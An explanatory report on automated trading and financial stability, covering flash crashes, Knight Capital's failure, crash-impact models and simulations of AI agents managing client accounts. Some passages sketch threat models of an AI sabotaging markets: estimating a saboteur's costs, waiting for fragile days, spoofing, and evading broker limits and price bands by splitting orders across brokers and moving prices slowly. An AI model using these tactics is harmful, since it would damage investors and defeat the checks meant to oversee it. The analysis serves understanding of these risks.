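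Investigators usually look for intent in messages and phone calls. In the 1990s, William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that Nasdaq market makers almost never quoted many large stocks in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept spreads at 25 cents or more. The Justice Department built its case partly on recorded calls in which dealers pressured others who broke the convention. Two Q-learning traders that enforced a similar convention through prices would make no calls. Their owners might have asked only for profit, and their tables of scores would contain nothing that amounted to an agreement. Goldstein concludes that regulators may need a new approach, since algorithms can reach the same outcome without communication or intent.

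Regulators could instead judge trades by their effects. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation already covers trades that are likely to give misleading signals about a price, whether or not the trader meant to mislead. But honest informed trading also moves prices, so a rule based on effects alone could punish a firm for being large or right. Such a rule would also do little about traders who hold back, since a small order sends no obviously false signal.

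Joseph Harrington has suggested a more precise test, which is whether an algorithm rewards restraint by its rivals and punishes competition. A regulator with access to the software could run the same experiment as Dou and colleagues, forcing one trader to compete harder and watching how the others respond. This would expose a price-trigger strategy without requiring evidence of intent. But it would miss collusion that results from a shared learning flaw, because those traders don't respond when a rival competes harder. That collusion would still harm other investors by making prices less accurate and the market less liquid.

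## What flash crashes and failed algorithms show

Automated trading can disrupt a market even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. In the best-documented cases, simple programs followed bad instructions, and official investigators later reconstructed the events almost second by second.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces the main findings of an investigation by SEC and CFTC staff. Fears about Greek debt had already made the market weak and erratic. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 *E-mini* contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. It sold the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against a further fall.

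It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price.

| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling. Standing orders to buy E-minis have already shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have bought about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000. The price falls about 3%. |
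| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7%, and standing buy orders shrink to $58 million. |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system pauses trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to rise. |
| 2:51 | The program stops selling. |
| 3:08 | The price is nearly back to where it was before the crash. |

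High-frequency traders are firms that use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. They bought many of the first contracts, then sold them on, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, although few of the new trades involved a buyer who wanted to keep the contracts.

Under a rule like this, a program's own sales can trigger more sales. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands ten times within a minute. A sale of 1,000 contracts then creates a volume of 10,000, and the program sells 9% of that, or 900 contracts, in the next minute. If each contract changes hands more than about 11 times, the program's sales grow every minute even if nobody else has any new reason to trade. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) describes a rise in volume equal to about 14 times the size of the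 sale, though other people's orders also contributed.

Between 2:32 and 2:45, the program sold about 35,000 contracts, while long-term buyers bought only about 50,000 more than they sold. Its sales therefore equaled about 70% of the net purchases by traders willing to hold the contracts, even though its participation rate was only 9%. A trader who relied on the square-root law would have expected little trouble at that rate.

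The crash then spread to individual shares. Many market makers' programs shut themselves off when prices moved too far, and their staff had to decide whether to restart them. Some feared that the price data were wrong, or that exchanges would cancel some of their trades and leave them with unwanted positions. Others suspected a disaster they hadn't heard about yet. A significant number of market makers withdrew completely. Orders to sell at any price were then filled at *stub quotes*, which market makers post far from the market price to satisfy a formal duty to quote, and some shares sold for a cent. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. The exchanges cancelled these trades that evening, but not those with smaller price deviations.

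The program sold its last 40,000 or so contracts after the pause, when there were many more buyers and the price was rising. It sold more during the recovery than during the fall, so the size of the order can't explain the crash by itself.

### The dispute over causes

Journalists identified the seller as the fund company Waddell & Reed. According to CNNMoney (2010), the company said it was one of perhaps 250 firms trading E-minis at the time and had not intended to disrupt the market. Its sale was 1.5% of the 5.1 million contracts that Kirilenko and colleagues count for the day. Within the previous year, the company had made a sale of similar size without a comparable crash. It had combined manual trading with programs based on price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

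Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders, whom many people blamed instead, did not cause the crash but made it worse by trading as they did every day. Using confidential records that identified every account, they found 16 high-frequency accounts and measured how their holdings responded to prices, second by second, over four days. The pattern hardly changed while prices were crashing.

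High-frequency traders routinely took the last few contracts available at a price just before the price changed. On the three days before the crash, they made 34% of the purchases that used up standing offers, but 58% of those among the last 100 contracts before a price rise. On a calm day, this costs slower traders a little money. In a falling market, the same behaviour on the selling side uses up bids faster and gives ordinary market makers more reason to leave. Kirilenko and colleagues could not measure the cost of this behaviour directly, because the CFTC cut off academic access to the data after they published their first results.

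Another possible cause emerged in 2015, when US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. Sarao had used a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel before anyone could accept them, a practice known as *spoofing*. Prosecutors estimated that on 6 May 2010 these orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up more than a fifth of the sell orders in the E-mini book. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. The fake orders may have weakened the market by persuading other traders to sell or to stop buying. But they don't explain why it collapsed when it did, because Sarao switched the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall.

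These accounts are compatible. A seller sold quickly into a thin market, traders passed the contracts among themselves, and potential buyers held back. Investigators can show that each of these things happened, but they can't test whether the crash would still have occurred if one of them had been absent.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital's failure on 1 August 2012 has a much clearer cause. Knight was a US broker and market maker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to *Power Peg*, a trading function that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier:

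1. Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. When Power Peg was in use, a counter told the router to stop once a customer's order was complete.
2. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the system, and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the old on-switch for Power Peg.
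4. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.
5. On 1 August, customers' orders on that server switched Power Peg back on. Without the counter, it kept sending orders for shares that the customers had already received.

The router turned 212 small customer orders into over four million trades in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second. It bought and sold 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight ended up with unwanted holdings of $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions of $3.15 billion in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

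Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to the router, so exceeding it did not stop the orders. Technicians then guessed that the new code was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on Power Peg on those servers too.

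In 37 of the stocks, Knight did more than half of all trading during the 45 minutes and the price moved by more than 10%. Much of Knight's loss probably came from the price impact of its own orders, since it bought at prices it had raised and sold at prices it had lowered. The exchanges cancelled trades in only a few stocks, so Knight bore nearly all of the loss. It survived on $400 million of emergency investment and merged with a rival the next year.

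### Treasury bonds, sterling and a typing error

On 15 October 2014, the price of US government bonds jumped and fell back within 12 minutes, with no important news. The yield on the ten-year bond, which moves in the opposite direction to its price, dropped by 0.16 percentage points and then rebounded. The joint official report, U.S. Treasury (2015), finds no single cause. The large trades that morning were no bigger than on other days, and none seemed to trigger the jump. Total trading volume reached a record, but there were fewer standing orders. Banks widened their spreads and for a time offered few or no bonds on the main electronic trading platforms. High-frequency firms kept their spreads narrow but offered smaller quantities.

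Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) still think, in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, that one fast buyer could have caused the price jump. If they are wrong, prices can jump sharply in the world's most liquid government bond market without an unusually large order. Supply there also depended on a few firms. The ten most active high-frequency firms accounted for more than 90% of high-frequency firms' trading in the bonds themselves.

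Two years later, at around midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell by nearly 10% against the dollar in about 40 seconds, then recovered most of the loss within ten minutes (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*, 2018). Currency trading came to more than $5 trillion a day, but few people were trading pounds at that hour. BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017) also mentions *stop-loss orders*, which are instructions to sell once a price falls to a certain level, and sales by traders hedging options. According to the FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash*, banks and other dealers then made the fall worse by withdrawing from the market.

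On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares mistakenly entered an order for $444 billion. The FCA found that the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of this and passed $189 billion to an algorithm, which began to sell it in pieces. The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader noticed and cancelled the order, about 15 minutes after entering it. Several European indexes fell sharply for a few minutes.

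Citigroup's algorithm was designed to spread the sale over the rest of the day, which probably prevented a far larger crash. Waddell & Reed's program sold $4.1 billion in about 20 minutes. At that pace, Citigroup would have sold twice as much as it did before anyone intervened.

### Why the usual formula fails in a crash

With a constant of 1, the square-root law would have predicted a fall of only 0.13% in the 2010 flash crash. Waddell & Reed's order was about 1.5% of a normal day's trading in US shares and E-minis combined, and daily volatility was 1.07%. The E-mini fell by 5.12% in five minutes, about 40 times the predicted fall. For the formula to give a fall that big, the company would have had to sell about 23 normal days' worth of that combined trading.

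Kyle and Obizhaeva compare five crashes in which the size of the sales is known. They use their own model as well as the square-root law:

| Crash | Sales as a share of daily volume | Square-root law | Kyle and Obizhaeva's model | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929, sales by indebted investors | 265% | 3.3% | 46% | 25% |
| 1987, automatic sales by large funds | 67% | 1.1% | 17% | 32% |
| 1987, George Soros's sales | 2.3% | 1.3% | 6.3% | 22% |
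| 2008, Société Générale | 28% | 0.6% | 11% | 9.4% |
| 2010, Waddell & Reed | 1.5% | 0.13% | 0.6% | 5.1% |

Unlike the square-root law, their model makes price impact proportional to order size and gives the same share of daily volume more impact in a busier market. They estimate that trading in the whole stock market runs about 225 times faster than in a typical smaller stock. Selling 5% of a day's volume in index futures is therefore like selling 5% of a small stock's volume every day for 225 days. If they are right, an AI that moved from single stocks to index futures for the greater liquidity could badly underestimate its impact.

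The model comes within a factor of two for the three crashes that lasted days. For the two that lasted minutes, its predictions are too small by factors of about 3.5 and 8. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that the gap arises because very fast selling makes other traders expect terrible news, and the price recovers when none comes. Waddell & Reed sold about 15 times faster than usual for such an order. If temporary impact is proportional to speed, the predicted fall rises from 0.6% to about 9%, which is more than the actual fall.

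These comparisons are weaker than they look, because Kyle and Obizhaeva chose events in which prices had already collapsed. They left out large sales that weren't followed by a crash, including an earlier one by Waddell & Reed. Other people were also selling during the events they chose. In January 2008, share prices were falling around the world when Société Générale sold €50 billion of futures that a rogue trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had bought. The bank argued that it had kept to 8% of trading on any exchange and that its sales had no serious impact. The square-root law can be accurate for the average order and still be of little use for predicting the impact of the worst one.

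The average is a poor guide in a crash partly because several effects multiply each other. If selling a million shares initially lowers the price by $1, and every $1 fall triggers stop-loss orders for 400,000 more shares, those orders lower the price by another 40 cents. That triggers further sales, and the total fall is $1.67. If half the buyers leave, selling a million shares initially lowers the price by $2. Each $1 fall then triggers sales that lower it by another 80 cents, and the total fall is $10. If two-thirds of the buyers leave, each $1 fall causes a further fall of $1.20, and the price keeps dropping until new buyers arrive.

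Investors who have borrowed add to this when falling prices force them to sell, as do funds whose rules require them to sell as prices fall. In July 1987, a defender of *portfolio insurance*, a strategy of this kind, told Congress that a 4% drop in share prices might require the funds that used it to sell $4 billion of shares. By Kyle and Obizhaeva's estimate, those sales would have caused nearly another 4% drop, so three months before the October crash, the market was already close to the point where falls could sustain themselves.

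### The cost of causing damage

Price impact limits a trader who wants to make money, but it doesn't restrain a faulty program or a system that pursues some other goal even at a loss. The orders of such a system do damage by moving prices, which is easier when the market has fewer buyers.

Knight's router kept trading through losses that nearly destroyed the company, until people stopped it after 45 minutes. At the same rate, a full trading day would have cost about $4 billion. Knight would have run out of money before then, but not immediately, because buyers of US shares had three working days to pay in 2012. They now have one. A system that kept trading regardless of losses would be limited by how much its broker and lenders allowed it to trade before they demanded money.

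The 2010 crash gives a rough idea of what sabotage would cost. The program sold about 35,000 contracts during the fall. Even if it had sold them all at the bottom and bought them back at the original price, it would have lost about $100 million. A 5% fall temporarily removed around $770 billion from the value of US shares. A saboteur could not count on such a large effect, since the market was unusually fragile that day. But it could wait for a fragile day, and recover its losses if it also held derivatives that gained from the fall. Spoofing might be cheaper still, because an order that nobody accepts has no trading cost.

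So far, the damage from flash crashes has mostly been brief. BIS's *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017) notes that they have generally had no immediate consequences for financial stability, though they could undermine confidence in markets. Kirilenko and colleagues think flash crashes probably have little effect on how well markets allocate money and risk. Lasting losses fall on those who sell near the bottom, such as small investors with stop-loss orders. Even a crash that reverses in ten minutes can bankrupt a heavily indebted fund if its lenders sell its holdings before prices recover.

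### Halts and price bands

The five-second pause in 2010 is the most encouraging evidence that simple safeguards can work. When the pause began, there were standing orders to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts. During it, some of the selling pressure eased and buyers returned, and Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more such pauses. One success is limited evidence, since the price might have turned around then anyway. A pause also depends on buyers who have money and are willing to come back. In 1929, according to Kyle and Obizhaeva, a group of New York bankers put together about $750 million to buy shares, against forced sales of about $1.2 billion in the worst week. Kyle and Obizhaeva think the bankers' effort helped keep the fall smaller than their model predicts.

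The US also had a rule for halting the whole stock market, but prices didn't fall far enough on 6 May 2010 to trigger it. Regulators later lowered the threshold. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. The 7% rule would have stopped trading on 6 May, when the index was down more than 8% at its lowest point. The rule did stop trading on four days in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. Trading restarted smoothly each time, but on three of those days the market closed below the level that had triggered the halt. A halt can give people time to check whether a fall makes sense, but it doesn't keep prices from falling further if there is good reason for them to.

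A badly designed halt can make selling worse. In January 2016, China introduced rules that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of the opening. Investors who feared being locked in had a reason to sell before trading stopped, and the authorities abandoned the system that week.

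The SEC and the exchanges at first introduced a five-minute trading pause for individual US stocks whose price moved 10% within five minutes. Since 2013, price bands have largely replaced this rule. Most large companies' shares can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes, and trading pauses if the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds. The bands prevent sales for a cent in normal trading hours, but on 24 August 2015 they caused nearly 1,300 pauses, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Market makers couldn't easily work out what a fund was worth while some of the shares it held weren't trading, so some funds fell much further than their holdings.

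Some markets lack automatic trading halts. In 2014, exchanges had them for US Treasury futures, but the platforms where the bonds themselves traded did not.

### Checks before an order reaches the market

A halt takes effect only after prices have moved. The US *market access rule* requires brokers to catch dangerous orders earlier. Their systems must block orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit, as well as orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they repeat previous ones. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

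The rule already applied to Knight in August 2012. Knight checked orders entering its router but not those leaving it. Comparing the two would have shown that it was sending far more shares than customers had asked for. It also had no firm-wide limit that could automatically block orders. Ten months earlier, another Knight system had lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on test data, and the firm had fixed only that fault. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

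Citigroup had more controls, but they still let $189 billion through. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's bank supervisor, describes how they failed. The order set off 711 alerts, but the pop-up window showed only the first 18, and the trader could dismiss most of the 711 without reading past those. The system had no absolute limit on an order's total value, although Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York did. One monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of 234 warnings about suspended orders. Another team, covering for absent colleagues, failed to react to 284 more. Two UK regulators fined the bank a total of about £62 million.

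Only the failures of these checks become public, so nobody can tell from these cases how many disasters the checks prevent. Even at Citigroup, they blocked more than half of the order. But both firms had a legal duty to control their systems and had received warnings. In both cases, a simple limit that no trader could override would have prevented most of the damage.

### Programs that could not adapt

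None of the programs in these cases could plan, or change its method when something went wrong. Waddell & Reed's program followed one rule about volume. Power Peg repeated an instruction because its counter was missing, and Citigroup's algorithm split up an order that a person had mistyped. A current AI agent might have noticed that the price had fallen 3% in four minutes, or that 212 small orders had turned into 397 million shares. If so, these cases overstate the risk of simple accidents with such an agent.

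Stopping an AI system that was working against the safeguards would probably be harder than stopping a flash crash or a failed algorithm. A limit on order size catches a typing error because the person who made it isn't trying to avoid the limit. An AI could learn the limit from the orders a broker rejected, then send smaller orders through several brokers, none of which would see the total. It could move a stock's price slowly enough to stay inside the price bands. It could also wait for a time when a modest sale might do the most harm, such as midnight in London.

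Capable AI might also help as a market maker. On 6 May 2010, market makers withdrew largely because they couldn't tell whether they were seeing a malfunction or a catastrophe. An AI that could tell within seconds would have had good reason to buy E-minis at 2:45, and its buying might have ended the crash sooner. If the bad news had been real, the AI would have recognized that too and withdrawn before anyone else.

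## When one AI model directs many accounts

An AI system can gain influence over markets without winning any money from other traders, because people may ask it to manage or advise on money they already have. If ten million clients each entrust an AI with $50,000, it directs $500 billion. An AI trader with a profit ceiling of $10 million a day, as in the earlier example, would need about 200 years to earn that much.

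Price impact does little to stop an AI from taking over the management of accounts, because a client's shares can usually move to a new manager without a trade. Price impact matters only once the AI changes what its clients own. Trading profit is therefore a poor measure of this kind of influence, which depends on how many people trust the AI and how much freedom they give it.

Influence over clients' money is easier to lose than a trader's own profits. Clients can withdraw their money, and their instructions may rule out whole classes of investment. A registered US adviser also has a legal duty to act in its clients' interests, which forbids it, for example, from buying a share for itself just before telling millions of clients to buy it.

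### Index funds and Aladdin

BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, managed about $14 trillion at the end of 2025, much of it in index funds. Its 2024 revenue was about $20 billion, roughly half of what Jane Street made from trading in 2025, but it has far more say than Jane Street over who runs listed companies.

Large fund managers influence companies by voting their shares. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst calculated in 2022 that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together held a median of about 22% of the shares of S&P 500 companies and cast about 25% of the votes, since many other shareholders don't vote. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small hedge fund with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, won three seats on the oil company's board after all three managers backed some of its candidates.

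An index manager has much less control over prices. It has to hold roughly what the index holds, so it can't sell off a company's shares because it dislikes the chief executive. Its voting power is also limited, since some BlackRock clients now choose how to vote their own shares. A manager that presses a company too hard can also lose the right to use the shorter disclosure form for passive investors. When the SEC's staff tightened their interpretation of this rule in February 2025, BlackRock and Vanguard briefly stopped meeting with companies.

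BlackRock also sells Aladdin, software that investment firms use to track what they own, estimate how much they could lose in various crises, and place trades. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that about a third of Aladdin's clients together had $21.6 trillion on the system. Vanguard and State Street were among the users. BlackRock earned only about $1.6 billion from all its technology services in 2024, and selling the software gives it no votes and no authority to trade for the firms that use it. But firms that rely on the same risk estimates may decide to sell at the same time, even if no one at BlackRock wants them to.

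An AI that managed accounts could have more control than BlackRock gets from either its index funds or its Aladdin software. The AI could choose which shares to buy and when, and place the trades itself. An index fund manager can't make those choices, and firms that use Aladdin make their own decisions. If clients also let the AI vote their shares, it would have influence over companies as well as prices.

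### A thousand small orders

When 1,000 accounts each sell 0.01% of a day's trading in a share, together they sell 10%. If investors trade $1 billion of the share a day, σ is 2% and c is 0.84, as in the earlier example, each account sells $100,000. By itself, such an order would lower the price by about 0.017% and cost the account $11 in price impact.

If all 1,000 sell during the same day, the square-root law gives a fall of 0.53%, about 32 times as much as when one account sells alone. Each account loses about $350 on average. A client who looked only at their own order would not guess that it had helped cause the fall, and an adviser who estimated the cost one account at a time would greatly underestimate it.

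The same accounts would move the price much less if they decided independently. If each were equally likely to buy or sell, the numbers of buyers and sellers would typically differ by about 32. That imbalance would equal 0.3% of the day's trading and move the price by about 0.09%.

That agreement needn't be planned. An AI might give 1,000 clients the same sensible advice after a piece of news. A system trading to move the price could hide its purpose well, because every trade would look small and reasonable for the client concerned. It would also be hard to say who held the combined position, since the rules for adding accounts together were not written for accounts that share an AI model.

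### A simulation of AI wealth managers

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, studies what might happen if many small investors handed their portfolios to AI agents, meaning systems that can place trades as well as recommend them. Kohli cites a survey of 938 US investors from March 2026, in which 62% said they used AI tools for investment decisions. In the simulation, each client has an agent that works like this:

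1. It forms a view of 20 shares. Part of the view is common to all AI models, part is specific to the model behind the agent, and part reflects the client's own circumstances. It also expects recent returns to continue.
2. It updates the client's portfolio when the two of them talk, which happens more often after a large market move.
3. It checks the client's risk every day. Half of the agents reduce their shareholdings when prices become too volatile. Three in ten halve them after the portfolio falls more than 15% from its peak.
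4. It trades immediately. The agents' combined orders move prices according to a version of the square-root law, and the new prices feed into the next day's risk checks.

Kohli took the underlying share returns from 20 large US companies between 1990 and 2022. In the main scenario, agents control 5% of the market. A day's trading is only about 0.4% of the market's value, so if the agents all cut their shareholdings by a tenth, they would have to sell as much as the whole market trades in about 1.3 days.

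The agents' views are much less varied than the number of clients suggests. Kohli assumes that 40% of the variation in each view is personal to the client. Of the rest, 48% is common to every AI model and 52% is specific to one. One provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, so two randomly chosen clients have about a 66% chance of sharing a model. The correlation between their views is therefore

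0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49.

As with correlated bets, the effective number of independent views can't exceed one divided by the correlation. Here that limit is about two, whether the agents serve a thousand clients or a hundred million. Even if every client used a different model, the limit would rise only to 3.5, because the models have so much in common. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) makes the same point more generally, that adding agents doesn't reduce a risk that comes from the model they share.

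### Shared opinions and shared rules

Crash risk did not rise when more of the agents used the same AI model, although a market with only two independent opinions might be expected to crash more often. It did rise with the agents' share of the market. Kohli measures this risk by the five-day fall in the whole market, caused by the agents' own trading, that is exceeded only 1% of the time. This loss was 0.62% when agents controlled 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%.

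Opinions about individual shares mostly move money from one share to another. An agent that prefers Apple to Exxon sells Exxon to buy Apple, which hardly affects the market as a whole. The risk checks, by contrast, make agents sell everything at once. Most of the market-wide selling came from these checks, instant trading, and clients who talk to their agents more when prices move.

Shared opinions even softened the falls slightly in some simulations, because of the square-root law. Suppose agents have bought four units of one share and sold four of another, and an order for Q units moves a price by √Q. If the risk checks then make the agents sell one more unit of each, the first price drops from 2 to 1.73 above its starting point, and the second drops from 2 to 2.24 below. The average fall is about 0.25. Without the earlier trades, the same sales would have lowered both prices by 1. This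 benefit depends heavily on how the model treats price impact, and it was no longer statistically detectable when Kohli made impact proportional to order size.

Concentration in one AI model mattered much more when that model was wrong. Kohli gave agents falsely pessimistic information for five days, as might happen if someone tampered with a news feed. When the error affected only one provider, the market fell by 1.05% if that provider had 80% of the agents, 0.67% if it had 40%, and 0.19% if it had 10%. When the error reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% regardless of how the agents were divided among them.

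This second experiment seems closer to the case of a very capable AI that many people trust. In normal conditions, the simulated agents mainly disagree about which shares to own. A real AI might conclude that all shares were overpriced and tell most of its clients to sell. The effect would depend on how many clients it had, whether it was right or wrong, as it did with the false information. Concentration also led to crowding in individual shares, which matters to anyone who owns them.

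Kohli also replayed real crises with agents controlling 10% of the market. When COVID-19 hit in 2020, an index of the 20 companies fell by 39.7%, and the agents would have made that fall 8.6 percentage points deeper. In 2008 they would have raised the lowest point by about 1.5 percentage points, because they sold early and began to buy again before prices reached the bottom. Fast crashes were the main danger. Someone watching only the market's usual volatility would have missed this danger, because volatility barely changed even when agents controlled 15% of the market.

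### Which remedies worked

Kohli tested several remedies on the same simulated markets, with these effects on the market-wide loss:

| Change | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular AI models | No measurable change |
| Advice that depends more on the client | Up 6% |
| Heavy random noise in each agent's views | Up 12% |
| Trades spread over five days | Down 24% |
| A cap on agents' trading when it becomes heavy | Down 35% |
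| Different risk settings for different agents | Down 52% |
| Slower trades, a cap and different settings together | Down 63% |

Random noise was the worst option because it made the agents trade constantly, which left clients worse off by the equivalent of about 2.3% a year. The combination in the last row had no measurable cost to clients. Slower trading can even save them money because it reduces price impact.

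The best remedy also depended on the rule that caused the selling. When every agent cut its shareholdings in response to volatility, giving the agents different settings reduced the loss by 65%, while slower trading reduced it by 19%. All the agents respond to the same rise in volatility, so slowing them down doesn't change their decision to sell. When the agents sold in response to their clients' losses, slower trading reduced the market-wide loss by 34%, and different settings had no clear effect. Clients own different mixes of shares and cash, so they already reach the 15% threshold at different times.

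This suggests that regulators who look only at the market shares of AI companies could miss the problem. Kohli proposes an index based on the agents' combined trades, market volatility and price impact. In a test using 240 varied simulated markets, the index explained 56% of the variation in later losses in the markets not used to fit the forecast, while the concentration of AI providers explained essentially none. To protect privacy, each investment platform could add up its clients' trades, and regulators would see only the total for all platforms, plus a little random noise.

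There are good reasons not to take the exact figures literally. The agents in this simulation follow fixed rules and aren't language models. The market also has no professional traders who might spot what the agents are doing and either buy from them, softening a fall, or sell ahead of them, deepening it. The loss grows steadily with the agents' share of the market partly because Kohli built the square-root law into the simulation. The ranking of the remedies is more robust, since the combined package reduced the loss by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions.

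### Two kinds of AI in a run on a fund

In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested real language models in a simpler setting, along with Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that produced collusion in the trading simulations. In their experiment, 30 of a mutual fund's 50 investors must decide whether to take their money out early. Anyone who leaves gets $1, but the fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay them, which hurts those who stay.

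Suppose staying pays $1.20 if nobody leaves. If 20 others leave, staying pays $1, the same as leaving, and if all 29 others leave, it pays about 79 cents. Each investor therefore does better by staying if they expect fewer than 20 others to leave, and by leaving if they expect more. A calm outcome and a run on the fund are both reasonable, depending on what investors expect each other to do.

The Q-learning investors always acted together, all leaving when staying could pay up to about $1.12 and all staying when it could pay more. The language-model investors split, even though Anand and colleagues created them through 30 separate requests to DeepSeek's R1 model with the same prompt and minimal randomness. Some assumed that everyone would see the benefit of staying, some assumed that everyone would play safe, and others prepared for the worst. Tiny numerical differences between the requests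 were enough to change the model's reasoning.

Next, Anand and colleagues added a risk that the fund would fail and pay nothing, but raised the payoff from success so that staying was worth the same on average. The language-model investors took this into account and hardly changed their behaviour. The Q-learning investors withdrew, even when staying was clearly better on average. After a few unlucky results, they stopped choosing to stay, just as the Q-learning traders in the earlier study stopped placing large orders.

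The results changed again when each investor received a slightly different estimate of the fund's strength. The language-model investors now all reasoned in the same way, each choosing to leave if its own estimate was below a certain level. In one case, 14 stayed and 16 left purely because their estimates differed. When the estimates were very precise, nearly all of the investors switched from leaving to staying at the same point.

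Anand and colleagues conclude that an AI system's design greatly affects financial stability. Their results are somewhat reassuring about language models, but the disagreement appeared only when the right choice was unclear. When the fund was so weak that leaving was best whatever others did, all 30 left. In a real panic, most of the news may point the same way.

### Why AI agents might not herd

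Clients also give their agents different jobs. An agent managing a retired teacher's savings should hold safer assets than one working for a 25-year-old, and a pension fund's agent may have to keep bonds that a hedge fund's agent could sell. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) gave language models different strategies in a simulated stock market and found that the models followed them consistently. Large firms also have their own data. If such differences are big enough, two agents built on the same model could regularly take opposite sides of a trade.

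But different AI models agree more than one might hope. Kohli cites evidence that leading models behave more alike as they become more capable, and that two leading models' judgements of whether news was good or bad had a correlation of 0.78. Language models also extrapolate recent returns about three times as strongly as human forecasters do, so they could easily make the same mistake at the same time.

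But agreement isn't always harmful. If a company's main product turns out to be unsafe, its shares should fall, and it does little good for half of the agents to miss the news. Agreement is dangerous when the agents are all wrong, or when a rule makes them sell regardless of their estimates of the shares' value.

Human investors also herd. Before the 1987 crash, funds used the same strategy, portfolio insurance, on a total of $60 billion to $90 billion of shares. In August 2007, hedge funds that used similar mathematical models tried to cut similar positions within days of each other. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), hedge funds using similar strategies with borrowed money are common in government bond markets, and their sales contributed to a recent rise in French borrowing costs.

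The important question is whether AI agents would herd more than the people and programs they replaced. Kohli compared the agents with a traditional *robo-adviser*, an automated service that manages portfolios by fixed rules. The robo-adviser used the same opinions as the agents but reviewed each client only once a month, with different clients reviewed on different days. The AI agents caused market-wide losses about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as the robo-adviser did, though the estimates are imprecise. Kohli did not compare the agents with human advisers, or with clients who panic and sell everything on their own. An AI that talked its clients out of selling at the bottom could make a crash milder.

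### The Bank of England and kill switches

The Bank of England has discussed these risks publicly for several years. In a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall asked whether wider use of AI could threaten financial stability (Hall, 2024). Hall is an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the UK financial system. Financial Institutions News' *BoE looks at AI and financial stability* describes his worries that AI traders could make markets brittle and highly correlated, and that their incentives could drift away from the public good. He also warned that firms' heads of trading would be responsible if anything went wrong, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*.

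In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from the use of AI in financial markets at that time, though herding could become one (Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The committee later criticised the Bank for a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed, and said in April 2026 that it was already running simulations and analysing scenarios (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026).

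One of these efforts is a joint project involving the Bundesbank (Germany's central bank) and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) announced it in June. The researchers are building a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers, and will compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. They want to know what makes the AI managers' decisions alike, whether stress amplifies their reactions, and which interventions help. Kohli's simulation can't show what makes the decisions alike, because the similarity of the agents' opinions is one of its assumptions.

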